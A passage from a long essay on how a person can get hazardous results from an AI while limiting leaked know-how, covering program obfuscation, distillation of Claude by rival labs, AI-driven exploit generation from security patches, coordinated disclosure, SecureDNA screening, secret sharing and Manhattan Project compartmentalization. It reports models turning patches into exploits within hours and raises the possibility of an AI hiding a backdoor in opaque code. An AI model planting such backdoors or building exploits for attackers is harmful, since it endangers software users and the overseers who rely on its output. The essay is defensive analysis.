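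The full theorem is stronger. For a certain family of programs, anyone with a working version, however disguised, can quickly recover the entire original code, while someone who can only send inputs and see outputs learns practically nothing about that code. This holds even if the obfuscator has unlimited time.

But Barak and colleagues call their counterexample "somewhat contrived", and the theorem doesn't show that any particular useful program is impossible to hide. People can hide a password check, at least under idealized assumptions, by storing a scrambled fingerprint of the password and comparing fingerprints. The problem is trivial if someone could reconstruct a program completely by querying it, because they would learn nothing more from its file.

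The theorem also allows a simple solution for small jobs, which is to ask the AI for a complete list of the program's outputs instead of the program itself. Such a list reveals only what the program does, and Barak and colleagues observe that it would count as a perfect obfuscation if size didn't matter. For a tool with 10 bits of input, the list has 1,024 lines, but with 64 bits it would have about 18 billion billion.

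### The best that remains

*On Best-Possible Obfuscation* (Goldwasser and Rothblum, 2007) defines a weaker goal for larger programs. An obfuscation is *best-possible* if Bob can learn nothing from the file that he couldn't also learn from any other program of similar size that does the same job.

They showed that for efficient obfuscators this is equivalent to *indistinguishability obfuscation*, or iO, an idea from the 2001 paper. An obfuscator achieves iO if nobody can feasibly tell apart its outputs for two programs of equal length that do the same job. To see the link, suppose Bob has another program that does the same job as Alice's. He can obfuscate it himself, and since he can't tell the result from Alice's file, he can learn from it whatever he could have learned from hers.

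Goldwasser and Rothblum point out that their definition gives no absolute guarantee about what stays hidden. Its protection depends on what other programs exist. If a program of similar length could break the encryption without fast factoring, Alice's file won't reveal her method unless that program would reveal it too. If every program of that length has to use fast factoring, the file may reveal it and still count as best possible. The second case may be common in hazardous fields, where people ask an AI because nobody knows another way.

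### Obfuscation in 2025 and 2026

For a long time nobody knew whether iO was possible. *A quantum algorithm for one-shot signatures* (2026) credits Jain, Lin and Sahai with the breakthrough, a construction for general programs that rests on well-founded assumptions. The construction is far from efficient. In one earlier line of work, even after improvements, the output grew with the fifth power of the input program's size, so doubling the program's length made the output 32 times as large.

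*Diamond iO* (Suegami, Bottazzi and Park, 2025; last revised June 2026) still describes iO as "far from practical". The paper estimates that its scheme makes one step of an earlier approach at least 2¹¹⁸ times faster, but the remaining steps take so long that this hardly helps yet. The scheme also depends on a new mathematical assumption that other cryptographers have had little time to attack.

The code lags behind the theory. The slides for Suegami (2025), *Talk about Diamond iO at the Obfuscation workshop*, list the shortcomings of the implementation at that time: it encrypted only a key built into the program and left the rest unencrypted, one component could not be proven secure, and the settings might have been too optimistic. *The First Steps Toward Practical iO?*, a podcast newsletter about the same team's work, reports that obfuscating a 4-bit circuit takes over six hours and 50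 gigabytes, though a 16-line table could replace that circuit if "4-bit" refers to its input.

PSE, a group within the Ethereum Foundation, set the third quarter of 2026 as the target for its *Machina iO* project to handle at least 64 bits of input. PSE called that the first practical iO "beyond lookup-table scale". The project's roadmap was 10% complete.

In *HardCODE*, Saha, Sinha and colleagues (2025) claim the first practical demonstration of iO, with very small overheads. They assume a tamper-proof hardware module that keeps a secret key and does much of what the mathematics was supposed to do. They demonstrated it on a standard test circuit with only six logic gates. A requester who trusts such a module might find this useful some day, but an adversary could then attack the hardware instead of the code.

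People today obfuscate programs informally, for example by using meaningless names, tangling the control flow, or releasing compiled code without its source. Goldwasser and Rothblum noted in 2007 that practitioners relied on such techniques every day without proof of security. Informal obfuscation is still the only kind available for a program of ordinary size. It may delay attackers, but they already find flaws by analyzing compiled patches, and an AI that reads compiled code well would shorten the delay further. A requester should treat an ordinary program as readable unless a reconstruction exercise suggests otherwise.

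### Imitating a tool from its answers

Alice can instead keep the program on her own computer and let Bob send it inputs. This gives her a real black box without an obfuscator. She can also see what Bob asks and cut him off. But Bob can still record the answers and train an imitation on them.

AI companies now allege that this practice occurs on a large scale. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) alleges that three Chinese laboratories, DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to generate over 16 million exchanges with its Claude models. *Distillation* means training a weaker model on the outputs of a stronger one, and it is a standard way for companies to make cheaper versions of their own models. According to Just Security, an online law and security publication, OpenAI told a US House committee that DeepSeek employees had also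 harvested outputs from OpenAI's models.

These are accusations, and Lichtenberg (2026) reported Anthropic's as such in *Fortune*, placing it in a long-running argument over where fraud ends and normal industry practice begins. Anthropic competes with the three laboratories and campaigns for export controls that would hurt them, and it did not say how much their models had improved. Still, distillation is widely accepted to work in general, and the alleged numbers give a sense of how many answers a determined collector might gather.

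Sixteen million exchanges over 24,000 accounts is fewer than 700 per account, so a generous limit on each customer would not have stopped the collection. Even if every answer had been a bare yes or no, the total would have been 2 megabytes, ten times the size of the alloy program. A limit on answers protects a hazardous tool only if it applies to the combined total for everyone who might be working together. This is much easier with a dozen vetted users than with the public.

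Anthropic reports that some of DeepSeek's prompts told Claude to write out, step by step, the reasoning behind a finished answer, and that Moonshot later tried to reconstruct Claude's reasoning. If so, companies trying to copy Claude thought its explanations were worth extra effort to obtain. This is modest evidence that a tool that returns only results is harder to copy.

Current AI agents struggle to copy ordinary software this way, as their failures in ProgramBench suggest, but a tool that computes something simple is much easier to copy. If an alloy's strength were a weighted sum of the proportions of its metals, about a dozen queries would reveal the whole formula. The owner can slow copying by rounding the answers, accepting only a narrow range of inputs and charging for each query, but each of these measures also makes the tool less useful to honest customers.

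### What the requester gives up

An explanation is useful because it applies to more than one problem. An engineer with only a recipe for a heat-resistant alloy can make that alloy. If her next engine must also resist salt water, she can learn almost nothing from the recipe about what to change, so she has to go back to the AI. If she knew the method behind the recipe, she could start on the new alloy herself.

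Repeated requests also weaken the protection. After fifty recipes, a good metallurgist will start to see what they have in common, and a machine-learning system trained on them may detect the pattern sooner. Narrow artifacts therefore work best for someone with a single need. A requester with a long series of related problems gets answers in an inconvenient form and, eventually, much of the leakage she was trying to avoid.

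The other main loss is that people can't easily repair an artifact they can't read. Google's experience with AlphaEvolve shows what they would be missing. *AlphaEvolve* (Novikov, Vũ et al., 2025) describes a coding agent that uses several language models to improve an algorithm by editing its code. The agent produced a short rule that helps Borg, the system that assigns work to the machines in Google's data centers. Google DeepMind (2025) reported that the rule had been in use for over a year and recovered on average 0.7% of Google's computing resources worldwide.

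The rule is narrow in that it does a single job, but it is also readable. Google DeepMind counted this among its practical advantages, alongside good performance, because people can interpret the code, debug it, predict what it will do and deploy it easily. This is the company's account of its own product, but any engineer responsible for a large system would give the same reasons. If the rule began to waste machines after a change of hardware, someone could read it and find the line at fault. With an unreadable rule, they could only test it from outside, switch it off or ask for another.

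Code for a scheduling rule can be readable because nobody has a reason to hide how it works. In a hazardous field, readable code is easier for an engineer to fix but would also help a thief learn from it, and no known technique gives the benefit without the risk. A requester can reduce the problem by asking for readable code wherever the work is harmless and keeping the opaque part as small as possible. For example, a program that operates a laboratory instrument might be readable except for one table of settings.

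The opaque part then needs the most outside testing, because an AI could most easily hide a backdoor there. Its owner will also probably need an AI to maintain it.

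## Asking for a deployable defense instead of a method

A requester who only wants protection from an attack can ask the AI for a defense, such as a repaired library, a vaccine or a filter. But a defense usually has to reach many people, some of whom will be adversaries. How much hazardous know-how this approach keeps from them depends on what they can learn by studying the defense.

### From discovery to installation

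Suppose an AI has found the flaw in the file-reading library, and the requester asks it only for a patch. Several people still have to handle the patch before it protects anyone.

1. Someone confirms that the flaw is real and sends the patch privately to the library's maintainers, who look after its code and are often volunteers.
2. The maintainers check the patch, perhaps rework it, and add it to the library's source code.
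3. They release a new version of the library.
4. Firms that build the library into their products adopt the new version and send out updates.
5. Users install the updates, often after putting off a restart.

Only a handful of people know about the flaw until the maintainers change the source code. If the library is open source, that change exposes the flaw at once, before any user is protected. An adversary can compare the old and new versions, and if the new one refuses files that the old one accepted, he knows which part of the program to examine and roughly what kind of file causes trouble. With closed software, he has to wait for the update and compare compiled programs, which is harder.

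Even a well-run project leaves an attacker time to exploit a flaw after its fix becomes public. *Measuring LLMs' impact on N-day exploits* (Xiao, Abbott and colleagues, 2026) studied 18 Firefox security patches and found a median wait of 19 days between the public fix and the release that contained it. The paper calls that fast by industry standards.

### The race that a patch starts

Security researchers call a working attack on a flaw an *exploit*. Once a patch is public, adversaries race to build an exploit before users install the patch. Suppose, for illustration, that the share of machines still unpatched *t* days after release is e^(−*t*/30), so that the average machine waits 30 days. If an exploit is ready after 14 days, 63% of machines are still unpatched, compared with 97% if it is ready after one day.

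| Exploit ready after | Unpatched machines if the average wait is 30 days | Unpatched machines if the average wait is 3 days |
|---|---|---|
| 14 days | 63% | 1% |
| 1 day | 97% | 72% |
| 1 hour | 99.9% | 99% |

The damage also depends on how long machines stay open to attack after the exploit exists. If the average wait is τ days and the exploit is ready after *T* days, the total exposure, averaged over all machines, is

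∫ from *T* to ∞ of e^(−*t*/τ) d*t* = τ · e^(−*T*/τ)

With an average wait of 30 days, each machine is exposed for about 19 days if the exploit takes two weeks and 29 days if it takes a day. Cutting the adversary's time from a day to an hour adds only about one day of exposure. At that point the adversary has almost nothing left to gain from speed, and only the defenders can change the outcome. If they cut the average wait to 3 days, an exploit that takes a day causes about 2 days of exposure instead of 29.

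Real machines don't follow such a smooth curve. Medical devices and factory controllers may wait months for a maintenance window, and some machines never get the patch. The curve also begins at release, but an adversary who reads the public source code can start earlier. If he needs one day and the release takes 19, every machine is exposed for 18 days before the curve begins.

Maintainers still shouldn't keep quiet and leave the flaw unfixed, because that protects users only until somebody else finds it. Every machine is then exposed with no patch on the way. This risk is growing. According to Hackaday's *This Week In Security* (2026), the team behind OpenSSH, a program for logging in to remote computers, has repeatedly seen one researcher find a flaw with AI and another then find it independently.

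### How quickly a patch becomes an exploit

Working out an attack from a patch used to be slow and require specialized skill. The WannaCry attack of 2017 came 59 days after Microsoft released the relevant patch. Xiao and colleagues cite a 2020 analysis by the security firm Mandiant in which attackers took a month or more to exploit 16 of 25 flaws.

In 2008, Brumley, Poosankam and colleagues showed in *Automatic Patch-Based Exploit Generation is Possible* that software could automatically generate an exploit from a patch, which they believed was the first public demonstration of this. Their software compared the old and new versions of five Microsoft programs, without source code, and produced an exploit for each one. This usually took a few minutes, and under 30 seconds in the fastest case. They knew of no earlier public exploit for some of these flaws. They concluded that anyone who has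 received a patch should be assumed to have an exploit already.

Errata Security objected in *Automatic patch-based exploit generation* (2008) that this was overstated. Brumley and colleagues counted any input that broke a safety rule as an exploit, even if it only crashed the program. By Errata's account, they had automated one of the many steps in a fully working attack, in certain cases. The objection was fair at the time. Some of the researchers' inputs at first only caused a crash, and they had to launch the attack repeatedly to gain control. None of their three analysis methods worked on all five programs.

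Language models have since automated much of the remaining work. Xiao and colleagues at Anthropic gave several of the company's models, which had no internet access, the 18 Firefox patches and the old and new versions of the affected component. The strongest model, Claude Mythos Preview, produced a crash for 14 of the flaws, the first after about 12 minutes. It then built working exploits for eight of them in roughly 12 hours. The first exploit took just under an hour, so an adversary who had started when Mozilla published that fix would have had a working exploit about 18 days before the repaired Firefox came out.

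Mythos Preview could also exploit closed-source software. When tested on 21 flaws in the core of Windows, it built eight complete exploits for $15,700, or about $2,000 each. Microsoft had rated 14 of the 21 flaws as less likely or unlikely to be exploited, and the model triggered 13 of those 14.

*Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng and colleagues, April 2026) reports similar figures for two other exploits. One took half a day and cost under $1,000, and the other took less than a day and cost under $2,000. The flaws these exploits used were more than a year old, so the model might have read about them in training, although Carlini and colleagues doubt it. That could not have happened in the Windows test, because all its flaws came to light after the models' training data ended.

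These are a company's tests of its own models, and they cover only part of an attack. The Firefox exploits worked against one component in isolation. The Windows exploits give full control to someone who already has an ordinary account on the machine, so an outsider would still need a way to get access to it. The weaker models did much worse. Even with its safeguards off, Claude Opus 4.8 produced two Firefox exploits and no complete Windows exploit.

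Still, Help Net Security's *Week in review* (2026) relays a November finding by Google's threat researchers that, outside the laboratory, at least one criminal or state operation no longer needs a human to turn a new patch into a working attack. For ordinary software, the one-day and one-hour rows of the table are therefore the ones to plan for. Asking for a patch instead of a report hides the flaw from an adversary with a strong model for perhaps a few hours.

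### Anthropic's disclosure program

A patch is still the better request because it can end the danger as well as reveal it. But somebody has to check, adopt and install it, and Anthropic's program for reporting flaws in open-source software shows how much of the delay comes from those steps. The company uses its Claude models to find flaws and publishes a running count of the outcomes. Anthropic (2026) gives these totals as of 2 November.

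| Stage | Findings |
|---|---|
| Possible flaws that Claude models produced | 37,966 |
| Reviewed by outside security firms | 6,376 |
| Confirmed as real by those firms | 6,009 |
| Reported to maintainers, with or without that review | 5,087 |
| Acknowledged by maintainers | 3,635 |
| Patched by maintainers | 629 |

Anthropic describes the rate-limiting step as human triage and review, in which people confirm each flaw and judge how serious it is. The outside firms had reviewed only about a sixth of the candidates. Patching is also slow. Maintainers across 680 projects had fixed only 12% of the flaws reported to them, up from 6% in May, when Coopersmith (2026), in *Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard*, quoted a count of 97 patched out of 1,596 reported.

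VulnCheck, an outside firm that tracks vulnerabilities, judges the results more harshly in *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026). It counted only 217 findings marked as fixed, and noted that Anthropic had added nearly 12,000 findings since September but only 15 fixes. By either count, most of the reported flaws remain open.

Skipping the human review leaves maintainers to check the reports themselves. Anthropic sent 3,225 of its reports directly to maintainers, sometimes because they had asked for the raw findings, and warns that these may include false alarms. The maintainers of curl, a widely used tool for transferring data, rejected 19 of 34 published reports from Anthropic's automated scanner, according to VulnCheck. The outside firms had confirmed 94% of the reports they reviewed, although Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026) explains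 that this figure includes duplicates and real flaws that nobody intends to fix. By May, some maintainers had already asked Anthropic to send its reports more slowly.

The program also publishes a ledger of 7,349 entries. Each begins as a date and a hash commitment, a short fingerprint that fixes the content of a report without revealing it. After Anthropic has sent the report, the entry also shows the flaw's severity. The project's name and the type of flaw appear only when the disclosure period ends. An attacker therefore learns less from a new entry than from one of Project Zero's early notices, which name the product.

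Anthropic's *Coordinated vulnerability disclosure for Claude-discovered vulnerabilities* shortens that period from 90 days to 30 for serious flaws and 45 for others, starting with flaws that Anthropic reports in January 2027. Infosecurity Magazine's *Anthropic Cuts Disclosure Deadline to 30 Days For Serious Bugs* reports that Project Zero will also go down to 30 days by January 2028. Both teams argue that someone else is now likely to find the same flaw within 90 days. But in ITPro's *Companies will be given 30-day patch deadlines*, the security researcher Marcus Hutchins warned that maintainers may burn out and give up.

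Their worry is serious for anyone trying to limit what leaks, because if the deadline passes without a patch, the public gets a description of the flaw and no defense. Anthropic has already had to give maintainers an extra 30 days on serious flaws that had passed the old deadline.

The company will also generally wait 30 days after a patch before publishing the full technical details, so that users have time to install the fix. Its own measurements suggest that this wait won't delay an adversary with a model like Mythos Preview, who can recover the details from the patch in hours. The wait probably still slows people who have only weaker tools.

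### A head start for defenders

In April 2026, Anthropic announced that it would not offer Mythos Preview to the general public. It also started Project Glasswing, which gave the model to organizations that build or maintain critical software. Carlini and colleagues explain that the company wanted these defenders to start fixing software before similarly capable models became widely available.

Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) reports that about 50 partners found more than 10,000 serious flaws within about a month. Mozilla alone found and fixed 271 in one version of Firefox. By the end of July, partners had found at least 129,000 verified flaws of all kinds, and CNA's *Anthropic opens its most powerful AI models to more security teams* reports that Anthropic thinks the real total is at least five times higher, because only some partners answered its survey. Many of the flaws found may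 still be open, but partners can at least patch their own code without waiting for a volunteer to do it. Companies using another of Anthropic's tools on their own software fixed more than 2,100 flaws in three weeks.

Glasswing restricts who gets access to the model and when, but it does not limit know-how for the people inside it. A partner with the model can find flaws and can probably build exploits too, so in that respect Anthropic gave partners far more than any single report would. In October Anthropic merged the project into a program with three tiers of vetted users. Help Net Security's *Anthropic loosens Claude’s cyber restrictions for verified defenders* (2026) describes a test of the tiers on simulated attacks. Anthropic's safeguards blocked all 50 attempts by a user without approval, while a user in the tier for authorized attack testing met no blocks and completed 34.

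A head start helps defenders most when they can finish the repair before anyone else looks for the flaw. When a partner sends customers a patch, adversaries can still study it to find the flaw and attack customers who haven't installed it, although adversaries without a comparable model take longer. The advantage shrinks as other companies develop comparable models.

### Patches that reveal less

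Vendors can try to make a patch harder to read. One long-standing method is to bundle many fixes into a single release, so that an adversary has to work out which changes matter. Microsoft's release of November 2026 was an extreme case, with nearly 1,100 fixes, 63 of them rated critical. That many would overwhelm a human analyst, but for someone with a capable AI the main obstacle is cost. The Windows test covered 21 flaws for $15,700, or about $750 a flaw. At that very rough rate, an adversary could try the 63 critical ones for less than $50,000 and all 1,100 for around $800,000.

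Bundling also delays the fixes that are ready first. Hackaday reports that the OpenSSH team will now release more often instead of saving up fixes, and Mozilla has moved its small Firefox updates from a monthly to a roughly weekly schedule. The longer a fix waits, the more chances there are for details of the flaw to leak. A week later, Hackaday described a flaw in the Java programming platform that the firm that discovered it disclosed early because the details had leaked. Java's developers released their fixes the same afternoon. The month before, the same firm had lost control of the details of a flaw in PHP, another programming language.

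Staged release, in which a vendor sends an update to some machines before others, limits the harm if the update is faulty. But it is counterproductive for hiding a flaw, because the first recipients can study the patch while everyone else waits for it. Xiao and colleagues cite Windows Autopatch, a Microsoft service that typically takes seven days to offer a patch to 90% of a customer's devices and does not force a restart until day 11.

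Brumley and colleagues proposed a cleverer scheme in 2008. The vendor sends out the patch in encrypted form, over days if necessary, so nobody can read or install it yet. Once most machines have it, the vendor broadcasts a short key that unlocks it everywhere at nearly the same moment. This removes the download delay, but users who put off the restart are still exposed, and machines that are offline miss the key. If a few attackers already know the flaw, customers also remain vulnerable to them while holding a patch they can't yet install.

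Brumley and colleagues also considered obfuscated patches, in which the vendor scrambles the new version to hide the real change among thousands of irrelevant ones. They noted that better comparison tools might still reveal the change and that scrambling can slow the program down. Encryption and scrambling are of little use to an open-source library, because its maintainers publish every change in readable form.

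A requester can get more protection by instead asking the AI to rewrite the whole file-reading part of the library in a *memory-safe* language, a programming language that rules out most of the errors behind flaws of this kind. An adversary who compared the versions would see that all the file-reading code had changed, which wouldn't show him where the flaw was. He could still suspect that the old library had one, but he would have to search for it much as before. Xiao and colleagues recommend such rewrites because they remove many flaws at once, including ones nobody has found. However, someone has to check thousands of new lines instead of ten, and the new code may contain mistakes of its own. Carlini and colleagues report that Mythos Preview found a serious flaw even in a program written in a memory-safe language, in one of the places where such languages let programmers turn the protection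 off.

She can also avoid distributing the repair. If the vulnerable code runs only on a company's own servers, the company can install the patch there without publishing either version. This protects customers immediately and leaves an adversary with nothing to compare. It doesn't help with the library in the example, because thousands of other programs already contain copies of it.

### A hazard list that nobody can read

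Biologists face a similar problem with the filters used to screen DNA orders. Many companies make DNA to order, and careful ones check each order against a list of hazardous sequences before they fill it. A complete list would be a useful guide for an attacker. The genomes of well-known pathogens are already public, so hiding those entries gains little. But if a scientist or an AI identified a new hazard, adding it to an open list would draw attention to it, which is what Bostrom calls an attention hazard.

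SecureDNA, a free screening system run by a non-profit foundation, keeps both the list and the customers' orders secret. It uses an *oblivious pseudorandom function*, a cryptographic method that lets a server apply a secret key to data it can't see.

1. The DNA company's computer cuts an order into short overlapping pieces. It turns each piece *x* into a number *H*(*x*) by a public rule, raises that number to a random power *r*, and sends *H*(*x*)^*r* to a group of key servers.
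2. The key servers hold a secret key *k* in shares, so that no single server knows it. Together they return *H*(*x*)^(*rk*). They can't recover *x*, because they don't know *r*.
3. The company's computer undoes the power *r*, which leaves *H*(*x*)^*k*. It sends this fingerprint to a database.
4. The database holds fingerprints of hazardous pieces made with the same key, and reports whether there is a match.

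The arithmetic uses a number system in which nobody can feasibly work out an exponent from the result. If the database held unkeyed fingerprints, a thief who stole it could compute the fingerprint of every published genome and see which ones matched. With keyed fingerprints, he has to query the key servers for every guess, and they can limit how many guesses anyone makes.

A customer still learns roughly one bit of information about the list from each order, because a refusal shows that something in the order was on it. These bits add up, so the operators have to know who is ordering and watch for people who appear to be probing the list.

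This kind of defense also avoids the race. When the curators add a hazard to the database, every connected company screens for it from the next order on, and users don't have to install anything. Companies that don't screen at all remain a gap. Secrecy also makes the list hard to audit, since outsiders can't check whether somebody left out an entry, by mistake or on purpose.

### The unexplained repair of SHA-0

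A published fix can sometimes leave the flaw it corrects secret for years. In 1993 the US government published the Secure Hash Algorithm, a *hash function* designed by the National Security Agency (NSA). It turns a document of any length into a 160-bit fingerprint, and it is secure only if nobody can find two documents with the same fingerprint. Two years later the government replaced it with SHA-1, which differs from the original, now called SHA-0, by a single extra operation that shifts some intermediate data by one bit. The NSA said the change corrected a weakness but did not explain what the weakness was, much as it had earlier kept quiet about its part in designing the DES cipher.

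Anyone could compare the two versions, which were almost identical, but researchers outside the agency did not publish an attack until 1998. That year, Florent Chabaud and Antoine Joux showed how to find two documents with the same SHA-0 fingerprint in about 2⁶¹ steps, roughly half a million times fewer than the 2⁸⁰ or so that brute force needs. This was still too many to carry out in practice, and researchers produced an actual pair only in 2004. The method gave no advantage over brute force against SHA-1, which suggests that Chabaud and Joux had found the weakness the NSA had repaired, or a closely related one. The NSA has never explained its reasons in enough detail to settle the matter.

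Outsiders took three years to work out the weakness behind the one-bit repair to SHA-0, while Mythos Preview took about 12 minutes to trigger its first Firefox flaw. This is probably because browser flaws usually belong to familiar families, and an adversary can test a guess by running the program. The SHA-0 repair showed outsiders where to look, but they first had to develop a theory of how to attack such functions. A patch therefore reveals a weakness fastest to people who already have the general know-how and lack only the location. If an AI repairs a kind of weakness that nobody else understands, the patch may stay obscure for a while, but a requester shouldn't count on three years when her adversaries may have an AI that is good at mathematics.

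### Which defenses reveal the attack

A defense reveals an attack when it addresses a single weakness and adversaries can compare it with the unprotected original. An ordinary software patch meets both conditions, even when it is bundled or scrambled. A rewritten library doesn't single out one weakness. A repair on a private server or an entry in SecureDNA's database may be very specific, but adversaries can't inspect it.

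Vaccines are a mixed case. An adversary who obtains a vaccine can learn which part of a pathogen it targets, but not how to grow the pathogen or make it more dangerous. If the disease is already common, the adversary learns almost nothing. A vaccine against a pathogen that has never caused an outbreak reveals more, because it shows that somebody competent considered the threat real. A vaccine that covers a whole family of viruses protects against the same threat without pointing to one member.

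The requester might therefore ask for the memory-safe rewrite of the file-reading library if she has months to check it. If she suspects that others will soon find the flaw, she needs the ordinary patch, and she should have the product makers ready to ship it on the day the public source code changes.

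## Splitting a result across teams

A narrow artifact or a patch is enough when nobody has to carry out the hazardous method. But a company that wants to produce the AI's heat-resistant alloy needs staff who can melt, cast and coat it. If the full process were too dangerous for any one of them to know, the company could divide it among teams and tell each team only what its own job requires. This practice is called *compartmentalization*.

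A company can divide the work in different ways. One team might work out how to prevent cracking while another deals with rust. One plant might make a turbine blade and another its coating. Or the company might tell everyone the outline of the process, but give the proportions of the metals only to the melting team and the temperatures only to the casting team.

Wherever the company divides the work, someone or something has to combine the pieces. If the coating peels off the blade at 1,100 °C, neither team can find the cause without knowing something about the other's part. A manager, a machine on the production line, or the AI that devised the process could combine the pieces. A thief who can reach that manager, machine or AI doesn't need to approach the teams.

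### A secret that splits perfectly

Cryptographers can divide a stored secret so that one piece is useless on its own. *How to Share a Secret* (Shamir, 1979) starts from an older puzzle, in which eleven scientists want to lock their documents in a cabinet that opens only when at least six of them are present. They would need 462 padlocks, and each scientist would carry 252 keys, because for every possible group of five there must be a lock that none of the five can open.

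Shamir's scheme uses arithmetic instead of padlocks. Suppose the secret is the number 7, and any two of three people should be able to recover it.

1. A dealer picks a random number, here 3, and forms *f*(*x*) = 7 + 3*x*. He works modulo 11, which means that he keeps only the remainder after dividing by 11.
2. He gives the three people the shares *f*(1) = 10, *f*(2) = 2 and *f*(3) = 5.
3. The holders of the first two shares see the value change from 10 to 2. That is a step of −8, which equals 3 modulo 11. Going back one step from *f*(1) gives them *f*(0) = 10 − 3 = 7.
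4. The holder of the 10 can't rule out anything by herself. A secret of 4 would fit her share if the dealer had picked 6, a secret of 0 would fit if he had picked 10, and so on for all 11 possible secrets. He was equally likely to pick any of these numbers.

The leakage formula gives 0 bits for one share and about 3.5 bits, the whole secret, for two. The dealer can require *k* people instead of two by using a polynomial with *k* − 1 random coefficients. If one of the three people loses her share, the other two can still recover the secret.

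A requester can use secret sharing to store a derivation she doesn't want to destroy. She encrypts the AI's full report and splits the key among three custodians so that any two can rebuild it. A thief who steals one share can't read the report, but any two custodians who combine their shares can read all of it. Shamir describes a way to prevent this for a company that signs its checks with a secret key. A machine accepts cards from any three executives, rebuilds the key, signs the check and destroys the key, so no executive sees it.

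Research teams can't work with shares that reveal nothing. Such a share looks like a random number, which doesn't give a team the information it needs to cast, for example, a turbine blade.

### Parts that give each other away

Each team needs a meaningful part of the result, and people can usually infer something about the adjacent parts from it. If an alloy contains ten metals, anyone who knows the proportions of nine can calculate the tenth, because they add up to 100%. A casting team that knows only the temperatures can rule out any metal that wouldn't melt at them. An experienced metallurgist may be able to guess what the alloy is for from its two most unusual ingredients alone.

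When officials who classify government documents divide a secret into pieces, they must keep at least one key piece classified. *Classification of Compilations of Information*, a chapter on American practice that also appeared as an article in 1992, calls this the keystone principle. To decide whether a piece is safe to release, officials must assume that its reader is highly qualified in the field and knows everything already public on the subject.

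The chapter concludes that a mere collection of unclassified facts should be unclassified too. One of its arguments is that releasing an unclassified item does no damage, and any number of zeros add up to zero. Shamir's shares are a counterexample, because neither the 10 nor the 2 reveals anything alone, but together they reveal the secret. The chapter says that in such cases somebody made the mistake of not classifying one of the pieces. That is sensible, but it requires officials to foresee every harmful combination before they release the first piece.

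It can also be hard to say where the harm begins. The chapter gives a hypothetical case in which the location of one missile silo is unclassified but the locations of all 500 are classified, and nobody can say how to treat a list of 23, or of 499. Judges have disagreed about real cases. When a reporter asked for the Army's ratings of its 168 major combat units, a district court ordered their release, reasoning that different people could each request one. An appeals court reversed, accepting that the collection was more sensitive than its parts. In 1978, another court compared intelligence work to "the construction of a mosaic", and people now use *mosaic effect* to mean that harmless pieces of information can become harmful when combined.

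### Thirty insiders

Even an imperfect split can reduce the risk a great deal, at least on paper. Suppose thirty people work on a project, and each has a 2% chance of leaking what he or she knows. If all of them know the whole method, it leaks with probability

1 − 0.98³⁰ ≈ 45%

Now divide them into three groups of ten, each with one part of the method. Any given part leaks with probability

*p* = 1 − 0.98¹⁰ ≈ 18%

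An outsider who needs all three parts gets them with probability *p*³, or about 0.6%. If any two parts are enough to infer the third, he succeeds with probability

3*p*²(1 − *p*) + *p*³ ≈ 9%

Splitting the result across teams doesn't change the 45% chance that something leaks, but it makes most leaks less useful to an outsider.

If the outsider can guess two of the parts from public sources, only the remaining part protects the method. That part has an 18% chance of leaking if ten people hold it, but only a 6% chance if three do. So the requester should work out which part is hardest to guess and give it to as few people as possible.

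The calculation leaves out the person who combines the pieces. One manager who knows everything, with the same 2% chance of leaking, raises the risk from 0.6% to 2.6%, so most of the remaining risk comes from her. Five such managers raise it to 10%.

Multiplying the three probabilities is only correct if the leaks are independent, meaning that a leak from one group doesn't make leaks from the others more likely. A spy who recruits in all three groups breaks this assumption, as does a shared computer system, a shared grievance about pay, or a marriage between members of two groups. If there is a 1% chance that a burglar copies all three parts from one server, the total risk rises from 0.6% to 1.6%. Splitting the work more finely, among six groups of five, would bring the calculated risk below one in a million but wouldn't reduce the 1% risk from the burglar.

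The model also overestimates the risk, however, by assuming that every leak reaches the same adversary. Three rival companies that each have one part may never combine them.

Leaks also accumulate over the years. In Shamir's scheme, the dealer can counter this by issuing new shares of the same secret, which don't work in combination with old ones. A company can't similarly replace know-how its staff have already learned.

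### Groves's rule

The Manhattan Project, the American program under General Leslie Groves that built the first atomic bombs, was the largest trial of compartmentalization. According to the National Counterintelligence Center's *Security and the Manhattan Project*, the project's regulations limited people to the classified information they needed for their jobs. Employees worked in small teams that could neither inspect nor discuss each other's work. Administrators broke up the blueprints for the production plants, told manufacturers not to make and assemble an item in the same place, and spread orders for raw materials among several suppliers.

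Groves combined the parts himself. The National Museum of Nuclear Science & History's *Security and Secrecy* (2014) describes him as the only person who knew about the entire project. He also expected outsiders to try to combine the parts. In his memoir, excerpted in Isegoria's *Piecing together of bits of published information is a prime source* (2025), he explains that he wanted to keep out of print even material that would only draw attention to some phase of the work.

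In June 1943, Groves agreed with Arthur Compton and J. Robert Oppenheimer, the heads of the Chicago and Los Alamos laboratories, on terms for exchanging information between the two sites. The agreement listed what could be exchanged and named the people who could exchange it. For the most sensitive matters, Oppenheimer or a designated group leader had to travel to Chicago.

Oppenheimer insisted on open discussion inside Los Alamos. The Department of Energy's *Scientists and Security* describes a technical colloquium that soon became weekly. Groves complained that participants discussed too much of the overall project, and Oppenheimer replied that it was good for morale. They compromised by admitting scientists but not technicians. Groves still barred discussion of engineering details at other sites and of production schedules, although Los Alamos needed that information.

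Two scientists at Los Alamos were Soviet spies, and neither knew the other was spying. Klaus Fuchs supplied the description of the first bomb that Soviet designers set out to copy, and Theodore Hall's material confirmed and added to it. Stricter compartments might have limited what each could pass on, but people who design a bomb need to know a good deal about it whatever the rules are.

Spies also operated in laboratories without Oppenheimer's colloquium. At Berkeley, several employees gave information to local members of the Communist Party, who took it to the Soviet vice consul in San Francisco. The independence assumption does not account for networks like this. Fuchs and Hall acted independently of each other, but their information still went to the same government.

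### What people in compartments don't know

The physicist Leo Szilard told Congress after the war that compartmentalization had delayed a crucial insight about uranium by eighteen months, because "the two two's were in a different compartment". Szilard was among the policy's fiercest critics, and there is no way to check his figure. Another physicist, Edward Condon, quit Los Alamos after a month because he felt the policy made a difficult job nearly impossible.

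*Los Alamos From Below*, Richard Feynman's reminiscences of his time there as a young physicist, gives a more specific account of the harm. As Feynman tells it, the plant at Oak Ridge was learning to purify uranium, and most of its staff didn't know what the uranium was for or that too much of it in one place could start a reaction that would kill people nearby. The Army thought the plant would never hold a dangerous amount, but it had overlooked a fact that the physicists at Los Alamos knew well.

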